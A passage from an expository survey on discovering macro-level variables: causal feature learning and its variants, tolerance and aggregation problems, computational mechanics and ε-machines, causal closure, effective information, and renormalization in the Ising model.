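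One dataset came from the National Supported Work programme, a randomised trial of job training in the United States. The inputs were each person's age, years of education and whether they received the training, and the effect was the change in their income. With two clusters, the algorithm separated a mostly younger, trained group from a mostly older, untrained group. With three or four clusters, education played a larger role. Many untrained people under 20 fell into the same cluster as trained people of that age, which suggests that the training made little difference to them. A conventional regression on the same data also showed that older participants gained significantly more.

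This is a plausible finding about who benefits from training, but "young and trained" isn't a variable social scientists already used. Age was one of the inputs, so the algorithm did not discover age. Huang and colleagues also stress that the interpretation depends on randomisation. If young people who could earn more anyway had been more likely to skip the training, the two groups could have had similar incomes even if the training worked.

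The other main dataset came from an experiment that gave 3,347 people a free subscription to the liberal *Washington Post*, the conservative *Washington Times*, or neither. Huang and colleagues replaced background variables such as age, gender and voting history with cluster labels, then estimated each subscription's effect on political views. The original analysis had found that both newspapers moved readers in a liberal direction, though not significantly. With the clusters, each paper moved readers towards its own politics. The new result is more intuitive, but it is weak evidence for the clusters because the estimate that changed sign was never clearly different from zero.

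Neither analysis rediscovered an established social category. Brain research would offer another test. Caltech's *Causal Feature Learning*, a page about an open-source version of the software, proposes looking for variables such as personality in neural data and relating them to questionnaire answers.

### DeepCFL

Sridhar, Elmoznino and Swaroop (2023), in *Learning Macro Variables with Auto-Encoders*, start from a different definition. They require a macro-variable to be simpler than the micro-variable it summarises, to share information with it, and to have a simple relation to other macro-variables. Their method, DeepCFL, trains two autoencoders, which are networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. One handles the cause data and the other the effect data. The training objective, which appears on their poster, adds a penalty

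λ ‖f(x) − y‖² / var(y),

where x and y are the compressed cause and effect, f is a simple function such as a linear one, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Dividing by the variance of y stops the network from making the prediction trivially easy by shrinking all of its outputs towards a single value.

In one test, both the cause and the effect were images of handwritten digits, and the correct macro-variable was the identity of the digit. The researchers judged success by how well the compressed data separated the digits, and they report accurate recovery on synthetic tasks. People already use digits as categories, but the researchers had built the right answer into the task. The objective also rewards keeping details, such as the slant of the handwriting, that help to reconstruct the cause image even if they make no difference to the effect. Causal feature learning is designed to discard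 such details.

### How similar is similar enough?

Chalupka concedes that exact macro-variables have measure zero. Even where a real mechanism gives microstates similar effects, those effects are unlikely to be identical. No two wind maps have exactly the same effect on the ocean, so a strict causal partition would put almost every map in its own cell. Useful macro-variables in such systems must group microstates whose effects are only approximately equal.

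However, approximate equality does not give a unique partition. Suppose three wind patterns A, B and C lead to El Niño with probabilities .10, .14 and .18, and a scientist is willing to ignore differences of up to .05. A can be grouped with B, and B with C, but A and C differ by too much. So the scientist can choose {A, B} and {C}, or {A} and {B, C}. Neither partition is coarser than the other, and the data give no reason to prefer either. Exact equality avoids this problem because if A and B have the same probability, and B and C do too, then so do A and C.

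Algorithms resolve the ambiguity by convention. For example, merging any two clusters whose effects differ by less than .05 would put all three wind patterns together, including A and C. Chalupka tried merging by a threshold on simulated data with four true classes of cause and two of effect. Starting from six clusters of each, the procedure ended with four classes of cause and three of effect. The extra effect class was small and lay at the boundary between the two true ones. The El Niño study instead fixed the number of states, but a clustering program set to produce four groups will produce four even if the data don't contain four distinct groups.

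More data doesn't help to choose the tolerance. If every microstate has a slightly different effect, a larger sample detects smaller differences, so a purely statistical rule for merging microstates will produce more states as the data grow. The tolerance has to be based on something else, such as the purpose of the model. The difference between .10 and .14 might matter to an insurer with billions at stake but not to a fishing crew. In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, Kinney and Watson argue that the original method sometimes keeps distinctions that aren't worth keeping in practice and discards ones that are, and they propose a version that takes practical considerations into account.

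Continuous effects raise the same issue. Huang and colleagues extend the coarsening theorem to them by dividing the effect into intervals, but this can hide changes within an interval. If incomes are grouped in steps of $10,000, a programme that raises everyone's income from $12,000 to $18,000 appears to do nothing.

They also prove that large systems meeting a condition on how evenly the effects are spread have approximate partitions in which, for most pairs of a cause cell and an effect cell, any sufficiently large part of a cell has nearly the same average effect as the whole cell. This rules out large hidden subgroups that behave very differently, but not small ones. Because such partitions exist so widely, finding one is little evidence that a system has natural macro-variables.

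A partition that stays the same over a wide range of tolerances would be better evidence. In the example of the neuron that responds to horizontal bars, the two causal probabilities were .25 and .75, so any tolerance below .5 gives the same two classes. In Höltgen's experiments on simulated images with two true variables for each side, his method found two at all nine settings. On the Pacific maps, the number ranged from two to sixteen, the most the network could represent. But the two El Niño patterns appeared every time, so the evidence for them is much stronger than for any particular number of variables.

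## How do the discovered variables depend on the chosen effect and the available interventions?

The causal partition groups microstates by what they do to a chosen effect, so choosing another effect can change the partition. Take a glass stove plate that is either hot or cold, with a lamp underneath that makes it look red or black whatever its temperature. Someone touches the plate and describes its colour over the phone, with these probabilities:

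| Plate | Burns the hand | Is reported as red |
|---|---|---|
| Hot and red | .9 | .95 |
| Hot and black | .9 | .05 |
| Cold and red | 0 | .95 |
| Cold and black | 0 | .05 |

For the effect "burns the hand", the plate's two hot states form one group and its two cold states another, so the variable is temperature. For the effect "is reported as red", the variable is colour. Neither partition is coarser than the other. An algorithm with unlimited data on burns would never discover colour as a variable, because colour makes no difference to burns.

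### Changing the effect or the interventions

Making an effect more detailed can split the cells of the cause's partition but can't merge them. Let E be a detailed effect, such as the severity of a burn, and let F be a coarser version, such as whether there is a burn at all. Each value f of F covers a group of values of E, so for any microstate i

P(f | man(i)) = Σₑ P(e | man(i)),

where the sum runs over the values e that f covers. If microstates i and j give every e the same probability, these sums are equal too, so i and j give every f the same probability. Any two states that share a cell for E therefore share one for F. At the extreme, a camera that records every detail of the plate also registers an effect of the plate, and for that effect every microstate has a cell of its own. Anyone who wants one partition to serve every possible effect will end up back at the microstates.

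Finding the partition for each effect separately and then overlapping them can miss differences in how the effects occur together. Suppose a machine tosses two fair coins independently on its first setting, and on its second tosses one fair coin and places the other the same way up. Each coin shows heads half the time on either setting, so the partition for each coin alone groups the settings together. But the probability that both coins show heads is .25 on the first setting and .5 on the second, so the partition for the pair separates them. For the same reason, a regulator who studies banks one at a time could miss an arrangement that makes them fail together without making any one of them more likely to fail. Overlapping the separate partitions is enough if the effects are independent once someone has set the microstate, because the joint probabilities are then products of the separate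 ones.

The available interventions matter as well, most obviously when the effect is also micro-level. Two effect states then share a cell if they are equally probable after every manipulation. Taking a manipulation away removes one of these conditions and adds none, so a smaller set of manipulations can merge cells of the effect's partition but can't split them. Suppose a stove has three settings:

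| Setting | Unhurt | Red skin | Blister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | .6 | .2 | .2 |
| High | .2 | .2 | .6 |

An experimenter who can use all three stove settings will distinguish red skin from blisters. If the stove only goes up to medium, the two injuries are equally probable at every setting, so the experimenter will group them into a single state, "injured".

If an experimenter can no longer produce one microstate of the cause, the others stay grouped as they were. But gaining control of a background condition can split a group. Suppose one picture makes a neuron fire only if the animal is hungry, another makes it fire only if the animal has eaten, and the animal is hungry half the time. Both pictures produce firing with probability .5, so they share a causal class. An experimenter who can also control when the animal eats will find that the two pictures have different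 effects.

### A human judge as the effect

Chalupka and colleagues learned a category that people already have by choosing a suitable effect. They used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, and the effect was a person's answer to the question "Does this image contain the digit '7'?" They assumed that the answer for each image is certain, either yes or no. The visual cause of the answer is then whatever makes a picture a 7 to a human reader. The resulting partition of the images puts 1s and 8s in the same cell, since neither is a 7.

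The researchers trained one network for each of the ten digits on 5,000 images, half of them showing that digit. They then had each network alter 1,000 of its training images, using the smallest changes that might turn the target digit into something else or something else into the target digit. Two hundred online workers viewed the resulting 10,000 images, mixed at random so that each worker saw images from every network. Five workers labelled each image with a digit, or a question mark if they could not recognise one, and the majority decided whether it counted as the target. The researchers then retrained the networks using these judgments.

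The networks failed less often with each round. Their alterations also became larger, whereas the alterations in the earlier test with bars had stayed about the same size. Adding or removing a stroke that a person will notice requires changing many pixels, and the first networks had changed too few.

The effect in this experiment was a human judgement, so the experiment was almost certain to find a human category. This makes the experiment a direct way to learn such categories, provided that people can judge examples and the learner has the resources to ask them. The result is not evidence that a different effect would produce the same category. If the workers had guessed who wrote each digit, the experiment would have grouped the same images by handwriting.

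### Cigarette brands and early deaths

Kinney and Watson invented a table of smoking habits and ages at death to show why causal feature learning should take practical considerations into account. Each cell gives the probability of dying at that age if someone adopts the habit, followed in brackets by a utility, a number for how much one particular person values that combination.

| Habit | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over | Expected utility |
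|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | .026 (−950) | .25 (1,100) | .698 (2,100) | .026 (2,150) | 1,772.00 |
| Other brand | .024 (−990) | .25 (1,050) | .702 (2,050) | .024 (2,145) | 1,729.32 |
| Nothing | .001 (−1,000) | .05 (1,000) | .948 (2,000) | .001 (2,050) | 1,947.05 |

The two brands have slightly different effects, so the strict causal partition keeps them apart, although "smoker" would do for most purposes. A tolerance of .005 would merge them. For each habit, dying before 50 is exactly as probable as dying at 90 or over, so the method merges these two outcomes, and no tolerance can separate them. The merged outcome is causally correct, because the habits change both probabilities by the same amount, but it is useless to anyone deciding whether to smoke.

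Kinney and Watson's alternative, pragmatic causal feature learning, brings in the utilities. The expected utility of a habit c is

U(c) = Σₑ P(e | man(c)) u(c, e),

where u(c, e) is the utility of habit c with outcome e. For "nothing" this is .001 × (−1,000) + .05 × 1,000 + .948 × 2,000 + .001 × 2,050 = 1,947.05. The method merges two habits if both reach the highest expected utility on offer, or if both fall short of it. It merges two outcomes if they have the same utility whatever the habit. The brands now go together, and early death is separate from late death.

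However, the brands are grouped together because neither is the best choice, not because they are similar. Suppose the table had a fourth row for a daily dose of poison that always killed before age 50, with a utility of −1,000. Poison would join the two brands in the cell of inferior choices, although its expected utility is more than 2,700 below theirs. The cause's partition can never have more than two cells, so it can't help someone choose among the other options when the best one is unavailable.

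The partition also changes when an option becomes unavailable. For a smoker who can't quit, "nothing" is unavailable and Marlboro has the highest expected utility, so the method separates the brands again. In ordinary causal feature learning, removing a manipulation never changes how the remaining ones are grouped.

A less drastic version would group habits with nearly equal expected utilities and stop there. Kinney and Watson's published algorithm does something close to this. It clusters causes by their expected utility in passive data and leaves the division into best and rest to later experiments. In their simulation, four causes with expected utilities of 2.25, 2.25, 4.5 and 7.5 formed three classes.

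All versions need utilities as input. To rerun the El Niño study, Kinney and Watson invented an agent who strongly prefers water at 26 °C. They asked for four wind classes, as in the original, but only one stood out, an extreme version of the westerly winds that accompany El Niño. They interpret this result as reflecting the preferences of an agent who dreads El Niño and is indifferent to other weather.

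Kinney and Watson anticipate the objection that their algorithm only reflects the interests of whoever supplied the utilities, and reply that discovery is always directed at some goal. This reply works better for causes than for effects. The algorithm has to learn from data which winds lead to water at 26 °C in the Pacific, but its grouping of outcomes depends only on the utilities and would be the same if the ocean behaved quite differently.

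Philosophers also disagree about whether causation itself depends on the choice of variables. In James Woodward's interventionist theory, roughly, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) recounts that Woodward first defined causation relative to a set of variables and later removed this relativity, presumably to general approval because people think of causal relations as objective. The paper defends the earlier version. In any case, macro-level variables can depend on the chosen effect and still be objective. Once someone has specified an effect and a set of manipulations, an experiment can settle whether two microstates belong to the same macrostate, and a cigarette company and a health ministry should get the same answer.

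The theory gives less help with choosing the variables. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, argued that it constrains this choice too weakly, so it either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or leads to explanations that are too abstract. For example, if only a decision constrains the abstraction, a variable could simply divide every possible habit into "best" and "not best".

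### Trading detail against control

The causal information bottleneck of Simoes and colleagues can ignore cigarette brands without asking for utilities. It looks for a summary T of the micro-level data X that minimises

I(X; T) − β I_c(Y | do(T)),

where Y is the effect. The first term is the number of bits of information that T keeps about X. The causal information gain, I_c(Y | do(T)), is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y when someone sets T. The researcher chooses β, which is zero or more and fixes the price of detail in terms of control.

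Suppose the four states of the stove plate are equally likely and a hot plate always burns. Temperature takes one bit to record and gives one bit of control over burns, so its score is 1 − β. Recording the colour as well takes another bit but adds no control, so the score is 2 − β. A constant records nothing and scores 0. Temperature has the lowest score when β is above 1.

For someone equally likely to smoke either brand, recording the brand takes one bit. On the figures in the table, the brand gives about .00006 bits of control over the age at death, so including it improves a summary only if β is above roughly 16,000. But bits don't measure importance, and the difference between the brands amounts to two more deaths before 50 for every thousand smokers, which a health ministry would want to know about. The method also leaves the effect as the researcher described it, so it never merges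 early death with late death.

Simoes and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems, one of them based on the mouse genes. In that system, each of four positions on a gene may carry a mutation, which gives 16 microstates. A mutation at the first or second position alone adds 1 to body mass, and mutations at both add 4. A mutation at the third position does nothing by itself, but reduces the joint effect of the first two from 4 to 3. The fourth has no effect, although it correlates with body mass through the strain of the mouse. The correct summary has four values, for effects of 0, 1, 3 and 4. When the researchers set the method to maximize control, it found the correct summary in 95% of runs. The ordinary information bottleneck failed on the systems with confounding.

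The researchers specified how many values the method should use and gave it data on the strain so that it could correct for the confounding. With the right number of values and no reward for compression, the summary is the same as the causal partition of Chalupka and colleagues. The method's advantage is at intermediate settings of β, where it can drop distinctions that add little control, but the data don't determine which β is right.

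These settings merge microstates with different effects, so setting T to a value is ambiguous. Simoes and colleagues therefore need a rule for choosing among the microstates that realise the value, and in practice they treat them all as equally likely. Another rule could change the amount of control and therefore which summary is best.

### Setting a total means choosing its parts

According to Dong, Woodward and others accept that a variable is suitable as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined. Total cholesterol fails this test. So do most totals and averages, including employment rates and company sales, if their components have different effects. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, consider it infeasible to do without such variables. They propose to define an intervention on a macro-variable by both the chosen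 macro-value and its execution, a probability distribution over microstates with that value.

Their example is a pair of identical shops that sell two products. Both owners want to know how total sales affect revenue. Suppose the prices are €1 and €3, and sales of the two products vary independently and by equal amounts. In either shop's accounts, each extra item sold then goes with an extra €2 of revenue on average, since it is equally likely to be either product.

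- The owner of shop A sets the total by reproducing the mix of products that normally goes with it. Each extra item brings in €2, as the accounts predict.
- The owner of shop B leaves the cheap product alone and advertises the expensive one until the total is right. Each extra item brings in €3.

Zhu and colleagues call a macro-level relation confounded if setting the cause gives a different result from observing it. By this definition, total sales and revenue are confounded in shop B but not in shop A, even though the shops have the same customers, prices and accounts, and each product's sales and revenue are unconfounded. Another owner might raise the sales of both products by the same percentage by expanding into a country with similar customers. If the shop typically sells 30 cheap items and 10 expensive ones, an extra item then brings in the average price of €1.50.

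Aggregation can also remove confounding. Suppose every item on promotion leads the customer to buy another at full price. Promotions then confound the relation between full-price sales and revenue. Zhu and colleagues show that if the full prices differ enough from each other, the owner can choose a mix of products for which the confounding disappears from the totals. So we can't tell from data on the totals whether their relation is confounded unless we know how the intervention will be carried out.

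The execution in shop A has a general justification. Write x̄ for the total, x for a microstate and Ȳ for the aggregate effect. If nothing confounds the micro-variables with their effects, and the intervention draws x from its usual distribution given the total, then

P(Ȳ | do(x̄)) = Σₓ P(Ȳ | x) P(x | x̄) = P(Ȳ | x̄).

Setting the total then has the effect we would predict from passive data, even if we don't know the micro-level mechanisms. Zhu and colleagues call this way of setting the total the natural micro-realization. It depends on local circumstances, so "sell 100 items" would be a different intervention with a different effect in a town where people buy different things. It can also be expensive, since a company with thousands of kinds of shampoo would have to steer the sales of each one.

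If X influences Y and Y influences Z, the totals may also fail to form the same chain, because two microstates of Y with the same total can carry different information about X and have different effects on Z. The graph of totals then needs an additional arrow from X to Z, even though X affects Z only through Y.

Causal feature learning avoids these ambiguities only for the effect it started from. For example, "make the plate hot" specifies an intervention fully enough for an experiment on burns, but not for one on colour reports, where the result depends on what the experimenter does with the lamp.

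Methods that tolerate approximate macro-variables also have to choose how interventions are carried out. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) derives a measure of how inconsistent a macro-model is with the micro-model. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) averages the squared error over a fixed distribution of low-level interventions. A macro-model can therefore look accurate under one distribution and poor under another. Zhu and colleagues doubt that practitioners would agree on how to weight so many possible interventions.

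### Variables defined by an agent's actions

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) treats an agent's actions as the effect and groups the agent's possible histories of observations and actions. Two histories belong to the same group if the agent's future actions would have the same probabilities after either one, for every sequence of future observations. For a thermostat that responds only to the current reading, all histories that end in the same reading would form one group. This partition describes the agent's policy and can omit any feature of the world that the agent ignores.

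*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) simplifies models of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty by keeping what is causally relevant to a chosen property, such as a robot reaching its charger. The paper warns against expecting any automatic method to work for every model regardless of the property. Its method must analyse the whole detailed model before simplifying it, so for now it helps little with models too large to analyse.

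Actions can also serve as the interventions. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts ultrasound video. It groups regions of the image by how it expects them to respond to planned movements, with one set of groups for translations and another for rotations. On a measure of perceptual difference from the real video, its predictions scored 49% lower than those of the best competing method over four steps, and 30% lower over sixteen. The system predicts well, but its groups are causal only to the extent that its predictions are. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that supplying actions doesn't guarantee that the groups match the true hidden variables, and that consistent predictions don't imply strict consistency under intervention.

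## Does predicting a system's own future single out its variables?

Computational mechanics, which Crutchfield and Young introduced in 1989, uses a system's whole future as the effect to try to avoid having to choose one. Given a recorded sequence of measurements, it groups the possible past sequences by what they predict about all later measurements. The observational partition in causal feature learning follows the same rule, grouping images by what they predict about a single behaviour.

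### Causal states and the ε-machine

A history is the sequence of all measurements up to the present. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

for every possible future of any length. The ε-machine (epsilon-machine) of a process consists of its causal states and the probabilities of moving from one to another while producing each possible measurement.

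A standard example is the golden mean process, a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which no two 0s are adjacent. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after a 0 it is always 1. Only the last symbol helps predict future symbols, so there are two causal states, A for histories that end in 1 and B for histories that end in 0.

Let a be the long-run probability of being in A. The process enters A from A half the time and from B every time, so a = a/2 + (1 − a), which gives 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. The statistical complexity is the average number of bits it takes to record the causal state:

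C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ .918 bits.

The entropy rate is the uncertainty about the next symbol for someone who knows the whole past. The next symbol is a fair coin toss in A and certain in B, so the entropy rate is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3 bit per symbol. For a process like this one, where only the latest symbol matters for prediction, the past and future share C minus the entropy rate, or about .25 bits. An observer must therefore remember .918 bits to remove about .25 bits of uncertainty about the future.

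### Why the causal states are unique

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that causal states predict the future as well as complete histories do. They also prove that no equally predictive summary of the past has a lower statistical complexity, and that any equally predictive summary with the same complexity divides histories in the same way, except perhaps for histories with probability zero.

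The golden mean process shows what the proofs rule out. A summary that records the last two symbols has three values, 11, 01 and 10, each with probability 1/3. It predicts as well as the causal states but takes 1.585 bits, because it splits A into 11 and 01, which lead to the same predictions. A summary that merges A and B takes no bits, but it raises the uncertainty about the next symbol from .667 to .918 bits.

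The general argument is similar. If one cell of a partition contains histories from two causal states, its prediction mixes two different predictions, and the mixture is more uncertain than those two are on average. A partition that predicts as well as the causal states must therefore have every cell inside a single causal state. It is either the causal-state partition itself or a finer one, which takes more information to record.

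Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that the measurements and time steps are discrete, that the statistics don't change over time, and that the observer knows the exact probabilities and uses no outside information. Their result also concerns predictions of unlimited length, so someone who needs to predict only the next ten symbols may be able to use a coarser partition.

In practice, an algorithm has to reconstruct the states from data. It can group histories by the frequencies of the next symbol, then split any group whose members have different frequencies for the next two symbols, and so on. For the golden mean process, this procedure finds states A and B at the first step and never splits them. But there are about a million binary histories of length 20, and no two will have exactly the same observed frequencies, so the algorithm has to tolerate small differences, as causal feature learning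 does. Shalizi and Crutchfield expected the existing algorithms to find the true machine with unlimited data, but called for a better theory of the errors that arise with limited data.

Reconstruction also has to separate recurrent states, to which the machine keeps returning, from transient ones, which it leaves for good. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026), which applies ε-machines to rows of magnetic spins, interprets transient states as stages in an observer's synchronisation with the recurrent ones. For example, an observer who has not yet seen any symbol of the golden mean process should expect a 1 with probability 2/3, whereas the probability is 1/2 in state A and 1 in state B. The first symbol reveals which state the process is in, so the observer never returns to the initial state of ignorance.

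### The choice of measurements

*The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) calls a process's ε-machine its "effective theory", the counterpart of equations of motion in physics. But a process here is a sequence of measurements that someone chose, and other measurements of the same system can have a different ε-machine.

Suppose someone records only every second symbol of the golden mean process. After a 0, the next recorded symbol is 0 half the time, so the record no longer follows the rule against adjacent 0s. If they record only every tenth symbol, the probability of a 1 is .6670 after a 1 and .6660 after a 0. An observer would need millions of symbols to notice this difference, yet the strict definition still gives two causal states and a complexity of .918 bits.

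The direction of time also matters. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) describes a reverse ε-machine alongside the ordinary one, and Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that the two directions can differ in statistical complexity.

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, accept that the choice of measurements is subjective but argue that the system's dynamics determine the rest. They reject the view that macroscopic quantities describe an observer's ignorance, since an ice cube melts regardless of what anyone knows about it. Researchers start with whatever they can measure and want to predict, and the causal states then show which distinctions to add or drop. For example, a magnet's response to a field depends on earlier fields, but a researcher who also measures its present magnetisation no longer needs that history. In some liquid crystals, the rod-shaped molecules are the same at both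 ends, so a researcher who records which end points up can drop that distinction. Shalizi and Moore conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions", since a different choice of measurements will generally lead to different causal states.

This is a good defence of the objectivity of the answers, but it leaves the problem of choosing an effect largely unsolved, because someone still has to choose what to measure. Shalizi and Moore consider a cubic centimetre of argon. Its internal energy takes about 33 bits to record and its exact microstate about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. Each is its own causal state, the first for predicting the energy and the second for predicting every atom.

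Causal states can be too detailed even well above the scale of atoms. Predicting every pixel of a video of a garden requires keeping track of each leaf that will affect a later frame, while a person might only want to know whether it is windy. *Tools for network dynamics* warns that systems with many irregularly connected parts may have very many causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that it is easy to invent tasks for which the best rule of behaviour doesn't use causal states at all.

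Shalizi and Moore suggest comparing levels of description by predictive efficiency, which is the information a variable's past shares with its future, divided by the variable's statistical complexity. It is about .27 for the golden mean process. For argon, it is .87 for the internal energy in steps of a millisecond and .5 for the microstate in steps of a nanosecond. They call a coarser variable emergent if it has a higher efficiency than the finer one. This agrees with the intuition that energy is a good variable for a gas, but efficiency alone would be a poor criterion for choosing variables. Any perfectly periodic process has an efficiency of 1, so a light blinking regularly on the gas cylinder would score higher than the energy of the gas. Shalizi and Moore also say they can't explain why a few variables, such as temperature, are useful in systems with very different microscopic physics.

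### Causal states without interventions

The word "causal" in "causal states" is misleading. Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use causality in an extremely weak sense, in which one kind of event causes another if the second regularly follows it. Their theory contains no interventions. In a record of barometer readings and rainfall, for example, a falling barometer predicts rain, so the causal states distinguish histories by their barometer readings, even though moving the needle by hand would not change the weather.

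Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) write in *Software in the natural world* that the states support conclusions about interventions only if the record includes the whole system, or equivalently if the conditional probabilities stay the same under intervention. If the record also contained the air pressure and everything else that affects the weather, the barometer needle would no longer help to predict rain. Few real records are this complete, so causal feature learning applies the same rule to manipulations instead.

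### Hidden states and beliefs

Causal states can also differ from the states of the mechanism that produced the data. Suppose a machine has a hidden switch and prints a digit every second. When the switch is up, the machine prints 1, then flips the switch down with probability 1/2. When the switch is down, the machine either prints 1 and leaves the switch alone or prints 0 and flips the switch up, with equal probability.

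An observer who sees only the digits knows that the switch is up immediately after a 0. After n further 1s, the probability that it is down is n/(n + 1), and the probability that the next digit is 0 is half of that: 1/4 after one 1, 1/3 after two and 3/8 after three. Every value of n leads to a different prediction, so the process has infinitely many causal states, although an engineer would describe the machine with one two-valued variable. Shalizi and Crutchfield's definition also allows processes with a continuum of causal states.

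Each causal state in this example corresponds to a belief state, a set of probabilities for the hidden positions of the switch. There is evidence that neural networks learn such beliefs when trained only on prediction. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from known hidden processes. For one process, called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a plane. The network's residual stream is a list of numbers that each layer reads and updates. The researchers looked for a linear projection of it that matched the beliefs, and found a two-dimensional one that closely reproduced the fractal. A better representation of the beliefs also went with lower prediction error.

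This is good evidence that a capable predictor tends to learn the states that computational mechanics describes, at least on small artificial processes. But the researchers knew the hidden process, so they knew which shape to look for. Nobody knows the true process behind ordinary text or video. The result also gives little reason to expect a predictor to learn the variables humans use, since the network represented an intricate set of probability distributions over the hidden states, which is far more detailed than a list of those states.

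### Levels with their own dynamics

A system may have coarse levels that can be predicted without knowing the details below them. Rosas and colleagues compare such levels to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors.

Let X be a micro-level process and Z a macro-level process that is a function of it. Rosas and colleagues compare two ways of predicting the future of Z. The ε-machine of Z groups the histories of Z, while a new υ-machine (upsilon-machine) groups the histories of X. Z is causally closed if the two machines have equivalent states, so that the micro-level details add no relevant distinctions. They prove that this is the same as informational closure, the condition that

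I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

where I is the number of bits that two quantities share. Despite the name, causal closure also guarantees conclusions about interventions only if X includes the whole system.

The printing machine fails this test if X is the digit and the switch position together, and Z is the digit alone. The υ-machine has two states, one for each switch position, but the ε-machine of the digits has infinitely many. Ignoring the switch gives a coarser description of the machine but requires a more complicated theory to predict it.

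A related condition, computational closure, requires that the causal state of X always determine the causal state of Z. A scientist can then obtain the macro-level theory by merging states of the micro-level one. The digits of the printing machine fail this condition too, because the position of the switch doesn't determine how many 1s have appeared since the last 0. According to Rosas and colleagues, causal closure implies computational closure, but not the reverse.

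They also show how to look for closed levels without naming them in advance. A grouping of the micro-level causal states gives a causally closed level if, for any two groups, every state in the first has the same probability of moving to the second. Mathematicians call such a grouping strongly lumpable, and algorithms that search for these groupings already exist.

The search can return many levels. Suppose someone prints the golden mean sequence and chooses red or blue ink for each digit by tossing a coin. The digits are a closed level, but so are the ink colours, because nothing predicts them. A constant is also closed. Rosas and colleagues remove some of this excess by comparing the ε-machines. The ink colours and the constant both have a one-state machine, so they count as equivalent and trivial. Two exact copies of a process also count as one. This leaves a hierarchy of levels, not a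 single best one. A room that contains a clock and an independent thermostat has a closed level for each, and nothing in the theory favours either. Closure can therefore rule out bad variables, but choosing among the rest requires a purpose.

### Effective information

In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) chooses the level with the most effective information. This is the number of bits of information that the next state provides about the present one when an experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often. In one example, seven of a system's eight states lead at random to any of the seven, while the eighth always leads to itself. The effective information is about half a bit. Merging the seven states raises it to one bit, because each of the two remaining states always leads to itself. Hoel defines setting a merged state as the average of setting each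 of its microstates.

This average can make interventions ambiguous, as with total cholesterol. Suppose state a leads to a or b with probability .5 each, b leads to a or b with probability .4 each and to c with probability .2, and c always leads to itself. Merging a and b raises the effective information from .73 to .76 bits, the highest value for any grouping. On Hoel's definition, setting the merged state leads to c with probability .1. But the probability that c comes next is actually 0 if an experimenter sets the system to a, and .2 if they set it to b. The criterion of Rosas and colleagues would keep a and b separate for this reason.

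## Do the laws of physics pick out macro-variables by themselves?

The renormalization group is a family of techniques in physics for working out which features of a system still matter at larger scales. A physicist groups neighbouring parts of the system, finds the law that the groups obey, and then repeats this with the groups. Some quantities in the law grow with each step and others fade. The physicist doesn't have to name an effect of interest first, so the procedure might find macro-variables that don't depend on anyone's purposes.

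### Removing every second spin

The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising chain, a toy model of a magnet. Each site has a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbouring spins tend to align. The probability of an arrangement x is

P(x) ∝ exp(K Σᵢ xᵢ xᵢ₊₁),

where K is the strength of the tendency to align relative to the disordering effect of heat. Cooling the magnet raises K.

Suppose a physicist wants to describe only every second spin. Take a spin s that is to be removed, with neighbours a and b that will stay. It contributes a factor of exp(Ks(a + b)). Adding up this factor for s = +1 and s = −1 gives exp(2K) + exp(−2K) if a and b agree, and 2 if they disagree. The remaining spins therefore behave exactly like another Ising chain, with a new coupling K′ that satisfies

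exp(2K′) = [exp(2K) + exp(−2K)] / 2, which is equivalent to tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

The second form has a simple explanation. In a long chain, tanh K is the correlation between neighbours, and correlations multiply along the chain, so spins two places apart have a correlation of (tanh K)². Starting from K = 1, repeated removal gives:

| Spins kept | K | Chance that neighbours agree |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | .88 |
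| Every 2nd | .66 | .79 |
| Every 4th | .35 | .67 |
| Every 8th | .11 | .56 |
| Every 16th | .01 | .51 |

Any finite starting value of K shrinks towards zero in this way, so no matter how cold the chain is, spins that are far enough apart behave almost like independent coin tosses.

On a two-dimensional square grid, the spins look more disordered with each step if the starting temperature is above a critical value (K ≈ 0.44), as they do in the chain. Below that temperature, they look more ordered with each step, because most spins in the whole magnet point the same way.

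### Relevant and irrelevant quantities

A quantity is relevant if it grows as the physicist repeats the procedure near a critical point, and irrelevant if it shrinks. For the square grid, the gap between the actual and critical temperatures is relevant because it roughly doubles each time the blocks double in width. At that rate, a gap of .01 would grow to about .64 after six doublings. An irrelevant quantity that halved each time would fall from .5 to less than .01 over the same six steps. A slight attraction between diagonal neighbours shifts the critical temperature, but its other effects are irrelevant and fade as the blocks grow.

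This leads to universality, which means that systems with different microscopic details behave the same way at large scales. Some magnets and some fluids follow the same mathematical laws near their critical points, even though the magnets consist of spins in a crystal and the fluids of moving molecules. Their differences are irrelevant in the technical sense. Universality partly explains why a few variables are useful in systems with very different microscopic physics, a question that Shalizi and Moore left open.

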